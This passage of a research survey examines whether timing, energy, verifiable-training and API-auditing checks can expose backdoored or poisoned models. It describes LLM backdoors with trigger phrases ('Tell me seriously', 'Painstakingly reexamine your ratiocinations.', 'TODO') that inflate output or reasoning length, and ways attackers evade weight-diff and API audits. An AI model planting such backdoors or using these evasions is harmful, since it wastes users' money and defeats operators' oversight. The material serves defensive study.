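The figures measure different things. Sinha and colleagues report the range from the fastest to the slowest GPU, excluding extreme cases. If the times follow a bell curve, this range spans about 5.4 standard deviations, so their 22% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4%, and their 8% to about 1.5%. Wei and colleagues report their worst cases. Their GPT-style job also ran for only 30 training steps, and a longer run would average out some of the delays.

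Much of the variation in speed between GPUs is persistent. Of the ten slowest GPUs in Sinha and colleagues' matrix test on Longhorn, eight were also outliers in ResNet-50 training. When several GPUs train one model together, they all wait for the slowest at every step, so one slow GPU delays the whole job. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that a user who asked for four GPUs on these clusters would have received a slow one between 22% and 50% of the time. A developer who trains a clean model on one set of GPUs and a suspect model on another could easily mistake the resulting difference in training time for the effect of an attack.

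Harmless settings can affect training time even more. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), a small network trained in 0.18 seconds normally and in 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations, a setting that makes repeated runs give identical results. That is 2.7 times as long, the same factor as in the count of 8 units for a step under attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that batch size also has a "huge effect", because larger batches use more memory but shorten the training.

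### How many runs it takes to detect a slowdown

Suppose the running times of clean training have a standard deviation of 3%, slightly less than in the cloud benchmark. If a developer times one clean run and one suspect run, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 3%, or 4.2%. A slowdown of 13.8% is more than three times that. Chance alone would produce a slowdown that large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so one comparison is usually enough to detect it.

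A slowdown of 1% would disappear in the noise. To detect it, the developer has to average over many runs:

runs on each side ≈ 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the slowdown. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown. If s is 3%, detecting a 1% slowdown takes about 140 clean runs and 140 suspect ones, while detecting a 5% slowdown takes six of each.

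The same noise limits what researchers can claim about their own attacks. If run times vary by 3% and a researcher times one clean run and one attacked run and finds a gap of 0.2%, the 90% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points to either side. The measurement would be consistent with both no overhead and an overhead of 7%.

Both sides can measure a slowdown much more precisely by controlling the hardware. If the two programs run on the same GPUs with the same settings, the standard deviation might fall to 0.3%, and two runs of each program would then be enough to detect a 1% slowdown. The runs can also be short. Sinha and colleagues timed ResNet-50 over only 500 training steps. A developer who has a trusted copy of the code can compare its speed with that of a suspect copy in minutes, whereas comparing accuracy requires training both models to the end.

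An attack that waits for the loss to flatten would do nothing during the first 500 steps, so a test that covers only those steps would miss it. To catch it, the developer would have to start the test from a saved copy of a nearly finished model.

### Is there a stable baseline?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that running time can reveal an attack only if users know how long training should take on their hardware and with their settings. They say that no such baselines exist for many popular training frameworks. The measurements of variation support their argument in the case of a developer who trains a new model once on rented machines and has nothing to compare the run with. Even the 17% slowdown estimated for an attack on one step in ten could come from a slow GPU.

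The argument is weaker for large training runs, whose operators record the time of each step. Golden and colleagues describe a run on more than 64,000 GPUs in which the median step took 19.3 seconds and 5% of steps took longer than 21.6 seconds. If an attack made one step in ten last 2.7 times as long, those steps would take more than 50 seconds. A few very long steps are normal, for example when the program saves a copy of the model, but one in ten would be hard to overlook.

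If an attack begins partway through training, its step times can also be compared with those of the clean steps before it. At 19.3 seconds per step, a day contains about 4,500 steps. In Golden and colleagues' run, the standard deviation of the step time was roughly 1.2 seconds. If the steps varied independently, the daily average would be accurate to about 0.1%, and a lasting slowdown of 1% would stand out. In practice, a congested network or a hot GPU can slow many steps in a row, which makes the average less accurate. Normal step times can also change without an attack. Wei and colleagues found that the running times of one scientific program on Frontier became much more consistent after routine maintenance.

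An attack that slows every step equally from the beginning causes neither a jump in step time nor unusually long steps. To detect it, operators need an outside standard, which they can calculate from the number of arithmetic operations the model's design requires per training step. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the number of required operations completed per second divided by the maximum number the chips can perform per second. Extra passes through the network take time but do not count as required operations, so they lower the MFU. If training takes 13.8% longer, an MFU of 40% drops to about 35%.

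Honest suppliers differ in training efficiency by about as much as a 13.8% overhead. According to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, a report by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, one of Google's older cloud offerings had an MFU 10% below the market average when training a model of roughly 70 billion parameters, and 15 to 20% below for another type of model. An operator who knew only the market average could therefore attribute a 13.8% slowdown to the supplier. But SemiAnalysis publishes these comparisons so that customers can negotiate prices, and it argues that users of the slower machines should pay 10 to 20% less. A 13.8% overhead would add about $1.4 million to a $10 million run, which gives the operator a good reason to look for the cause.

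Operators can also test the hardware separately. Before each job, Wei and colleagues ran short tests of every GPU and the network. If such tests give normal results but training is slow, the operator has more reason to suspect the software. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* recommends that operators benchmark their clusters periodically, and *ClusterBench* (2026) presents a system for doing so continuously. These baselines describe the machines, so operators can use them even for a model that nobody has trained before.

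A team that notices a slowdown may still not suspect an attack. When Sinha and colleagues reported slow GPUs to the cluster administrators, the administrators looked for hardware faults. In a cluster cooled with mineral oil, they flagged the pump that stirs the oil. Golden and colleagues use their timing data to predict delays and decide where in a job to place a slow GPU. Neither study mentions tampering as a possible cause. A team whose run was 13.8% slower than expected would probably notice, but it might replace several GPUs before reading the code that computes the loss.

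## Can the deployed model's response time reveal an attack?

Al-qudah and colleagues inferred that their iris attack would not change the packet delay of a classifier hosted in the cloud, because the attack acts only during training. But a training-time attack changes a network's weights, so their argument holds only if the time the network needs does not depend on those weights. This is probably true of the iris networks. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, and multiplying by 0.3 takes as long as multiplying by 0.7. The network's design and the size of the picture fix the number of operations. According to Cinà and colleagues, one photograph takes about 2 billion operations in ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, and about 20 billion in the larger VGG16. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) points out that in ordinary dense networks the content of the picture hardly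 matters either.

For response time to stay the same, the hardware must also take equally long to process any number. Software for ordinary GPUs generally does not skip multiplications by zero, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) of attacks that slow models down. A corrupted iris network should therefore run as fast as a clean one on a typical cloud GPU.

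### When the weights affect the speed

The argument fails when the amount of computation depends on the network's intermediate values. Some chips, for example, skip zeros, and sponge poisoning exploits this.

Response time also depends on the input in early-exit networks, also called multi-exit networks, which stop processing an input as soon as they are confident enough. Suppose such a network stops at a confidence of 0.9, and an attack lowers its confidence in a picture from 0.95 to 0.70. The picture now has to pass through the remaining layers, so the answer takes longer even if it is still correct. The iris attack lowered confidence, so it could slow such a network even though it wasn't designed to.

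Object detectors draw boxes around the things they find in a picture. They usually propose many overlapping boxes and then remove the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a backdoor that slows this step when the trigger is present but maintains accuracy on clean pictures.

Response time varies most in language models, because they produce one token at a time and their own output determines when they stop. An attack that changes when the model stops also changes how long the user waits.

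An attacker can also tamper with the software that runs the model, and this need not slow the model much. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports negligible overhead for an attack hidden in such software.

### What a response time consists of

Inference latency, the time a deployed model takes to answer a request, has several parts when the model runs in the cloud. The operator can measure most of them separately, but the user can measure only the total.

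| Part | What happens | Can changed weights affect it? | What the operator sees | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The request and the answer travel between the user and the data centre | Only if the answer gets longer | Little beyond the data centre | Part of the total |
| Queueing | The request waits for a free machine | Yes, if the requests ahead of it take longer | The waiting time | Part of the total |
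| Batching | The request waits until the machine has gathered several to process together | Yes, if earlier batches take longer | The waiting time and batch size | Part of the total |
| Computation | The model works out the answer | Yes, if the amount of work can vary | The computing time | Part of the total |

Chatbot users see a little more, because the text usually appears as the model writes it. They can see when the first word arrives, how fast the rest follows and how long the answer is.

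Queueing can make a small slowdown much larger. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals,

average response time = t ÷ (1 − r × t)

where t is the average computing time in seconds and r is the number of requests per second. If t is 10 ms and 80 requests arrive per second, the average response takes 50 ms, not counting the network. If an attack raises t to 11 ms, the average rises to 92 ms. With only 10 requests per second, the same attack would raise the average from 11.1 to 12.4 ms. A busy server therefore makes an attack easier to notice, unless the operator's system starts extra machines whenever the queue grows. In that case the users notice nothing and the operator gets a higher bill.

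### How many requests it takes to detect a shift

The spread of response times differs between services, but an operator can calculate it from the logs. The formula for detecting a slowdown in training also works here, with requests in place of training runs and a standard deviation of, for example, 20 ms.

To detect a shift of 1 ms, the tester needs about 6,300 requests to each model, clean and suspect (2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 1²). An operator can reduce this number greatly by timing only the computation, which varies less. The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 2 ms for the computation alone.

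| Slowdown | Requests on each side, timing the whole response | Requests on each side, timing the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 25,100 | 250 |
| 1 ms | 6,300 | 63 |
| 2 ms | 1,600 | 16 |
| 5 ms | 250 | A few |

Detecting a 1 ms shift in response time takes 6,300 requests. A service that handles 50 requests per second receives that many in about two minutes, but a user who sends 20 a day would need most of a year. Most individual users therefore cannot practically detect a shift this small. Showing that there is no slowdown takes slightly more data, about 6,900 requests on each side for an equivalence margin of 1 ms.

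These numbers assume that the requests are independent, but requests in the same minute share the same congestion. A tester who times the clean model on Sunday night and the suspect one on Monday morning mostly measures the difference in traffic. Alternating between the two models reduces this problem. Running both on the same chip also helps, because some chips of the same type differed in speed by more than 10% in the *GEM* measurements. For a 50 ms computation, a 10% difference is 5 ms, far more than the shift in question.

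Timing the same input thousands of times is not enough either. Gu and colleagues explain in their survey that this measures noise from the clock and the machine, not how the attack's effect varies between inputs. With an early-exit network, for example, a single easy picture may show no slowdown.

### Medians and tails

Most response times are similar, but a few are extremely long, for instance because a connection failed and the request had to start again. One ten-second delay in a thousand requests adds about 10 ms to the mean but leaves the median unchanged. The median is therefore the better measure for detecting an attack that slows every request slightly.

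A backdoor slows only the requests that contain the trigger, so the median response time may not reveal it. Suppose responses normally take about 100 ms, and one request in fifty contains a trigger that makes the response take a second. The mean rises to 118 ms. The median and the 95th percentile (the time that 95% of responses stay below) hardly change, but the 99th percentile rises to about a second. If only one request in a thousand contains the trigger, even the 99th percentile hardly changes, and the operator would have to look at individual slow requests.

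The survey recommends reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time, with and without the attack. It also recommends reporting the delay for other users of the same machines, who may wait longer even though their requests are harmless. Estimating high percentiles takes more data than estimating the median, since only 63 of 6,300 requests lie above the 99th.

In a system with a deadline, such as a self-driving car, the average response time matters less than how often an answer comes too late. If the planning software waits 30 ms for an answer, an extra 5 ms is harmless when the model normally takes 20 ms, but makes it miss the deadline when it normally takes 28 ms.

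### Sponge poisoning: the same accuracy at a higher cost

Sponge poisoning is the clearest example of an attack that can leave accuracy unchanged while making each answer take more time and energy. Some chips skip operations that involve a zero, and these zeros often come from ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier work in which 44% of a network's operations, on average, involved a zero. A chip designed to skip them processed 1.37 times as many inputs in the same time and used half the energy.

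The attack removes the zeros. In the steps that the attacker controls, the training program lowers this quantity instead of the loss alone:

loss − λ × energy term

energy term = sum over all neurons of φ² ÷ (φ² + σ)

Here φ is a neuron's output, σ is a very small number and λ sets the strength of the attack. If σ is 0.0001, a neuron with output 0 adds nothing to the energy term, one with output 0.1 adds 0.99, and one with output 5 adds almost exactly 1. Training therefore strongly favors turning zeros into small non-zero numbers, since making large outputs larger barely increases the energy term. A small output may change the answer only slightly, but the chip still has to carry out the full multiplication.

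The attack's stealth depends largely on the choice of energy term. Cinà and colleagues also tried a term from earlier work, which rewards large outputs instead of non-zero ones. With that term, the attack mostly failed to raise energy use, and in one case it reduced accuracy from 77.1% to 18.9%.

They measured the effect with two ratios:

energy ratio = energy used with zero-skipping ÷ energy used without it

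energy increase = energy used by the corrupted network ÷ energy used by the clean one

An energy ratio of 0.6 means that skipping zeros saves 40% of the energy, and a ratio of 1 means that it saves none. The table gives the results of the stronger version of the attack, which tampers with 15% of the weight updates. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

| Network and data | Accuracy (clean → corrupted) | Energy ratio (clean → corrupted) | Energy increase |
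|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26 |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 |

For VGG16 on CelebA, zero-skipping saved 37% of the energy before the attack and less than 2% after it. The corrupted network used 57% more energy than the clean one, but it was also 2.6 points more accurate, so a customer who tested only accuracy would have preferred it. Cinà and colleagues suspect that using more neurons, each with a small output, helps the network find a smoother solution.

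These figures come from a simulation of a zero-skipping chip. They are good evidence that the attack removes the zeros, but weaker evidence about response time. Response time does not always rise in proportion to the number of operations, because a chip may spend much of its time moving data to and from memory.

### Could the customer set an energy limit?

A customer could refuse any network whose energy ratio is above some limit. Cinà and colleagues object that the right limit is hard to know in advance, since the ratios of their clean networks ranged from 0.627 to 0.767. To learn the normal ratio for a given design and dataset, the customer would have to train the network, which is the job they wanted to outsource.

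The objection is sound, but the paper's results show that a rough limit on the ratio would help. A limit of 0.80 would have accepted all six clean networks and rejected every corrupted one in the table, as well as those from a weaker version of the attack, whose ratios started at 0.811. However, 0.80 was picked after seeing these results, and a clean network of another design might exceed it. An attacker who knew the limit could also choose a smaller λ and stay just below it. On CelebA, a VGG16 network with a ratio of 0.79 would still use 26% more energy than the clean one, so the limit would reduce the damage by about half without revealing the attack.

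### Measurements on real devices

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on phones in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*. They ran small image classifiers continuously on two phone chips. The clean MobileNetV3 ran for about 37 minutes on the newer chip. The table shows the results for MobileNetV3 on that chip. They measured running time and power after the first ten rounds, when the phone had warmed up.

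| Strength of the attack (λ) | Battery used | Running time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 2,229 seconds | 6.3 watts |
| 1 | 17% | 2,027 seconds | 7.0 watts |
| 10 | 20% | 1,933 seconds | 7.0 watts |
| 20 | 21% | 2,033 seconds | 7.1 watts |

The corrupted networks used more of the battery but finished sooner, so someone who measured only the running time would have seen no slowdown. With a second network, MobileNetV2, battery use rose from 16% to 20%, while the running time increased by only 0.4%. On the older chip, Wang and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion.

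The evidence on energy is less clear than the battery percentages suggest. Energy is power multiplied by time, and by that calculation the corrupted MobileNetV3 networks used between 4% less and 2% more energy than the clean one, because their higher power and shorter run time roughly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues warn that Android's energy estimates can be very inaccurate and that phones slow down when they get hot. If a phone was cooler at the start of one run than another, that could produce differences of this kind without any attack.

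*Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* is about wearable devices, but it measured the increases in energy use and response time on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. Some readings were so small that the measuring tool recorded them as zero. It is unclear why the attack would slow this computer down, since ordinary GPU software generally does not skip calculations with zeros. With 10% sponge samples, accuracy dropped significantly on both datasets, so a customer might have rejected the model anyway.

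An attack can raise energy use without much change in response time on other hardware too. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. On chips made for them, a neuron that does not fire uses almost no energy. The paper's attack alters the inputs rather than the training, but the user would similarly get correct answers after about the usual wait, while the battery ran down sooner.

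### Models that write too much

To slow down a language model, an attacker does not need a special chip. The time for an answer is roughly

time to the first token + number of further tokens × time per token

An operator who monitors only tokens per second would not notice that a model writes twice as much as it should, because the time per token stays the same. If the first token takes half a second and each further token takes 20 ms, an answer of about 300 tokens takes 6.5 seconds and one of 600 tokens takes 12.5 seconds.

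Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained four open language models to write short or long summaries on request. In 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary, they added a trigger phrase such as "Tell me seriously" and replaced the short summary with the long one. The trigger made the corrupted models' summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and their summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. It changed the length of clean models' summaries by less than 7%. The corrupted models' summaries stayed accurate, so their content would have given readers no reason to complain.

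The cost of a request rises less steeply than the length of its output. Li and colleagues note that output tokens often cost about five times as much as input tokens. A typical legal text in their data has 1,108 tokens and its short summary has 30, so the request costs as much as 1,108 + 5 × 30 = 1,258 input tokens. A summary seven times as long raises this to 2,158, or 72% more.

A user who doesn't know the trigger would rarely write "Tell me seriously" before asking for a summary, so Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary word. Their models had learned to write short summaries when the instruction began with "Tersely", and the poisoned examples used "Briefly" as the trigger. The backdoor spread to similar words, such as "succinctly", which made the models write more. Clean models also wrote more when given these words, but the increase was much smaller. Many ordinary requests set off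 such a backdoor, so it does damage without any help from the attacker but is also easier to find.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an attacker more room to waste time. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor that makes such models reason at great length when given the oddly worded instruction "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." The reasoning became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K, an easier set. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 seconds, and 17 times as many take almost six minutes. A user would notice the wait but might assume the problem was hard.

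Liu and colleagues describe the attack as preserving the final answer, but their results support this only for the larger models. Accuracy with the trigger fell in 15 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and attack setting, by 86% in the worst case. Their formal condition for stealth covers only the answers to ordinary prompts, not the length of the reasoning before them.

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared output lengths on ordinary prompts. They trained five reasoning models to reason longer for each "TODO" at the end of a question, with models fine-tuned on clean data as the baseline. When the word appeared twice, the corrupted models wrote 2.9 to 5.8 times as many tokens as the clean ones. Their accuracy on MATH-500 was also 28 to 36 percentage points higher, so the extra tokens were not simply wasted.

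Without the trigger, the corrupted models' reasoning on the two mathematics sets was between 10% shorter and 27% longer than the clean models'. On a third set, which covers common sense and logic, all five corrupted models wrote 22% to 74% more than their clean counterparts. The absolute difference was at most 37 tokens per question, which take less than a second to generate at 50 tokens per second. A difference that small would be easy to miss among the normal variation in cloud response times, but the token count is exact and does not depend on the network, the queue or the chip. A tester with a clean model for comparison could have found the difference by counting tokens on ordinary questions, without knowing the trigger.

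## Who has a clean baseline to compare with?

Measures such as PDM and TTD are the difference between a clean model's value and an attacked model's value. Researchers can calculate them because they train both models, know which one is clean, and can keep everything but the attack the same. A victim usually has a single model, which they believe to be clean, so they have only one of the two values.

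What could stand in for the other number depends on how the victim got the model:

| Source of the model | What the victim has | Possible baseline | Attacks it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside firm trained it | Their own data and the finished weights | A second run by someone else | Poison in the victim's own data |
| A stranger fine-tuned it and put it online | The weights, and often those of the public base model | The base model | A backdoor already in the base model |
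| The victim trained it on tampered data or code | Everything, including the tampered part | A run with older data or a trusted copy of the code | Tampering older than the copy |
| The victim reaches it only through an interface | Answers and response times | Published weights, or answers recorded earlier | An attack already present in the weights or the recording |

Many victims do not use a clean baseline. The customer in *BadNets* relies on a target accuracy, and a developer who trains a new model once rarely knows how long training should have taken.

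### Retraining as a test

The most direct way to get a baseline is to train the model again. This takes as much compute as the first run, and a customer who outsourced training for lack of hardware has to pay someone else to do it. Retraining also requires trusted data, code and hardware, because the new model is clean only if the attacker has not tampered with the second run.

If Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack code sits in a public library and the customer hires a second firm that uses the same library, both models will have the backdoor. Their scores, training times and response times will match, and the customer may wrongly conclude that the original is clean. Retraining works better against the iris attack, which alters images only in one machine's memory, so a run on another machine from the original files would be clean.

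A clean baseline is hardest to get when the training data is poisoned. A second model trained on the same data would also be corrupted, and a developer who could identify the poisoned examples would not need a baseline. The developer could train the second model on an older copy of the data or on data from a different source, but then the two models would also differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

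Even when the customer has a clean model trained the same way to compare with, noise can hide a small loss of accuracy. Repeating an honest training run does not ordinarily produce exactly the same weights. If it always did, the customer could compare weights instead of scores, and any difference would show that the two runs had not been the same.

### Why honest runs end with different weights

Different seeds are only part of the reason that training runs give different results. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) measured how much the test accuracy of image classifiers varied between runs. With the seeds fixed, the standard deviation was still 74% as large as with different seeds.

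Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

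The deterministic mode of training software makes runs repeatable on one machine, but results can still differ between types of machine. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and got different models. A customer who retrained on another type of GPU would therefore get different weights even if the supplier hadn't cheated.

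### Repeating the run exactly

Verifiable training is meant to let someone else confirm that a training run followed its declared recipe. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a record of the run, including intermediate weights. A verifier then repeats parts of the run and checks whether the results match the recorded weights, with some tolerance because of rounding. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training. Papers including *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) disputed this. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later work showed that an attacker can produce false proofs with little effort.

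Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. Their method works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between GPUs, which are in the last digits.
2. Sometimes a result lies so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU would round up and another down. The trainer logs the direction of rounding in these cases, and the auditor copies it.
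3. Both store a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the point where the runs diverged, and the customer can use this as evidence against the trainer.

The auditor obtained exactly the same weights as the trainer for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The classifier's log was 96 megabytes per training step, which would come to about 7.5 terabytes over the full 100 epochs. The auditor needed only about 25 logged decisions per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

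Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every sum in software, so that ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs all produce identical results. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters this way and published its data and code, along with its weights from every 100th step. Anyone can repeat a single step on a home computer, and many volunteers together could check the whole run. On the same cluster, standard software would have been about five times as fast. Partly because of this slowdown, the developers used about a tenth as much training text as a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on benchmarks.

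Cryptographic proofs don't require a trusted auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. With their own method, training and auditing a similar step took six seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes a kind of proof that takes less computation but certifies only that the finished model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs chosen by an auditor. This is close to an accuracy test, which a model with a good backdoor passes.

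### Repeating only parts of the run

An auditor can avoid most of the computation by repeating only a random sample of training steps. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary GPU carries out the steps, and a protected area of a processor, which the trainer cannot tamper with, recalculates some of them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer's own machines keep a signed record of every update and replay 1% of the updates. With this method, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer.

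Whether a sample catches an attack depends on how many steps the attacker touched. If the checker repeats each step with a probability of 1%, then

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

where k is the number of tampered steps. For 250 tampered steps the chance is 92%, but for five it is only 5%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at every level of poisoning that would matter, but in their tests the tampering was spread evenly over training. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor that switches Pythia to German in just five steps. If a trainer slipped in five such steps and declared clean data for them, the replays would probably miss it.

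In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) again used a tolerance, but for gradients instead of weights. They measured how much gradients differ between ten types of GPU in honest training, and treated larger differences as tampering. They also tested the older weight comparison. An attacker who stayed within its tolerance could still change 60% of an image classifier's targeted answers when the checker compared weights after every step, and all of them when it compared weights only after every tenth step. The attacker changed none under the gradient check.

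They then looked at what an ordinary test would have shown. They manipulated an image classifier to give wrong answers to ten chosen images. This succeeded for all ten, and the classifier's accuracy went from 93.14% to 93.06%. In a language model with 4 billion parameters, ten similar manipulations succeeded while the share of tokens it predicted correctly rose by 0.02 points. The manipulations did not show up in these scores, but someone who repeated the manipulated steps could have caught them.

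| Method | What the checker repeats | Training time compared with normal | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The whole run | 1.2 to 1.4 times, plus the audit | None in their tests, since the weights matched exactly |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step, or all of them collectively | About 5 times | Misses tampering in steps that nobody repeats |
| Liu and Sharma | 1% of updates | Up to 1.19 times | Misses most attacks on a handful of steps |
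| Su and colleagues | 5% of the run | 1.14 times, including the checking | Misses most attacks on a single stretch of the run, and may reject honest runs |

The 1.14 refers to a fine-tuning run of a million steps, divided into 500 stretches of 2,000 steps. The checkers repeat 25 of these, so an attacker who tampers with one stretch has a 95% chance of escaping. To discourage tampering, the trainer must pay a deposit, which is lost if the tampering is caught. The check can also raise false alarms. When Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one dataset and applied it to another, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches. At that rate, about 24% of audits of honest runs would have at least one false alarm among the 25 stretches. At the average rate across their tests, 0.055%, about 1.4% would.

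All these methods check whether the trainer used the declared data and code, not whether the data and code are safe. They can expose a supplier who secretly adds poisoned examples, or chip faults like those that Breier and colleagues simulated. But if the declared dataset contains the poison, or the declared code contains the malicious loss function, an honest auditor will reproduce the backdoor exactly, so someone still has to read the data and the code. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that an audit does not remove bias but shows precisely what went into the model.

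### A public base model as the baseline

Many developers download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned from a well-known open one. The original is usually public too, so the developer can compare the two to look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this without the training data, by subtracting the original weights from the new ones.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods of this kind on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model. Each method finds the main directions in which the model has changed and translates them into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best method, which compares weights, put a word that names the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. This is promising,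 but the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to decide which of the listed words are suspicious.

An attacker can also adapt. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some of the backdoored models to stay close to the base model on ordinary prompts, which defeated the methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. Comparing weights still worked on these models, but it failed when the attacker reordered the network's hidden units or changed only certain layers, so no single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

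Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so a difference from the base model is weak evidence of an attack. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger first or second in several backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, where the phrase did nothing. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, and an auditor would still have to test what the phrase does. A victim has no such control model, because training one requires the attacker's prompts.

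### Models behind an interface

A customer who pays to use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights. If the model is an open one, they can run a trusted copy and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to both models many times and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Then

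distance = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the interface's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. For identical models the distance is close to zero.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark to the text, 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning for one purpose evidently affects other answers too, so a carelessly planted backdoor might show up on prompts without the trigger. A backdoor trained to match the original model's answers on such prompts, like the backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues, would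 be much harder to find this way.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. They did not establish the causes. Providers often compress models to save money, so a failed test does not prove an attack. A pass also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that it covers only the prompts the tester sampled. If the published weights themselves contain a backdoor, the interface will still match them.

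The later paper *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Honest providers also choose different settings for randomness, repetition and hidden instructions, which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by looking for individual answers that remain surprising after adjusting for the service's general style. Across 26 honest interfaces, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider answered 10% of requests with a different model, it detected this from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests never detected it once the researchers had set them to tolerate honest variation.

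The substitutes in those experiments were other models, not backdoored copies of the genuine one. A backdoored copy would probably produce fewer surprising answers, and even some ordinary models were hard to tell apart. In one of the 16 settings, the test failed to detect an older model from the same family even with 400 requests. Methods that identify a model by its closest known relative have a similar weakness. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that a model derived from the claimed model will resemble it most, so a backdoored copy could pass as genuine.

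For a closed model, the only reference may be the interface's earlier answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. A tiny change in the weights breaks this tie, and the model then begins with the same word every time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, their test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per interface per year.

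Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 monitored interfaces changed. For one of these changes, the provider's public log showed that it had replaced the model with a newer one. With so many routine changes, an alarm would rarely mean an attack, but the customer could use it to decide when to repeat their other tests. An attack that happened before the first recording would be part of the baseline and would raise no alarm.

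### What a researcher's comparison implies for a victim

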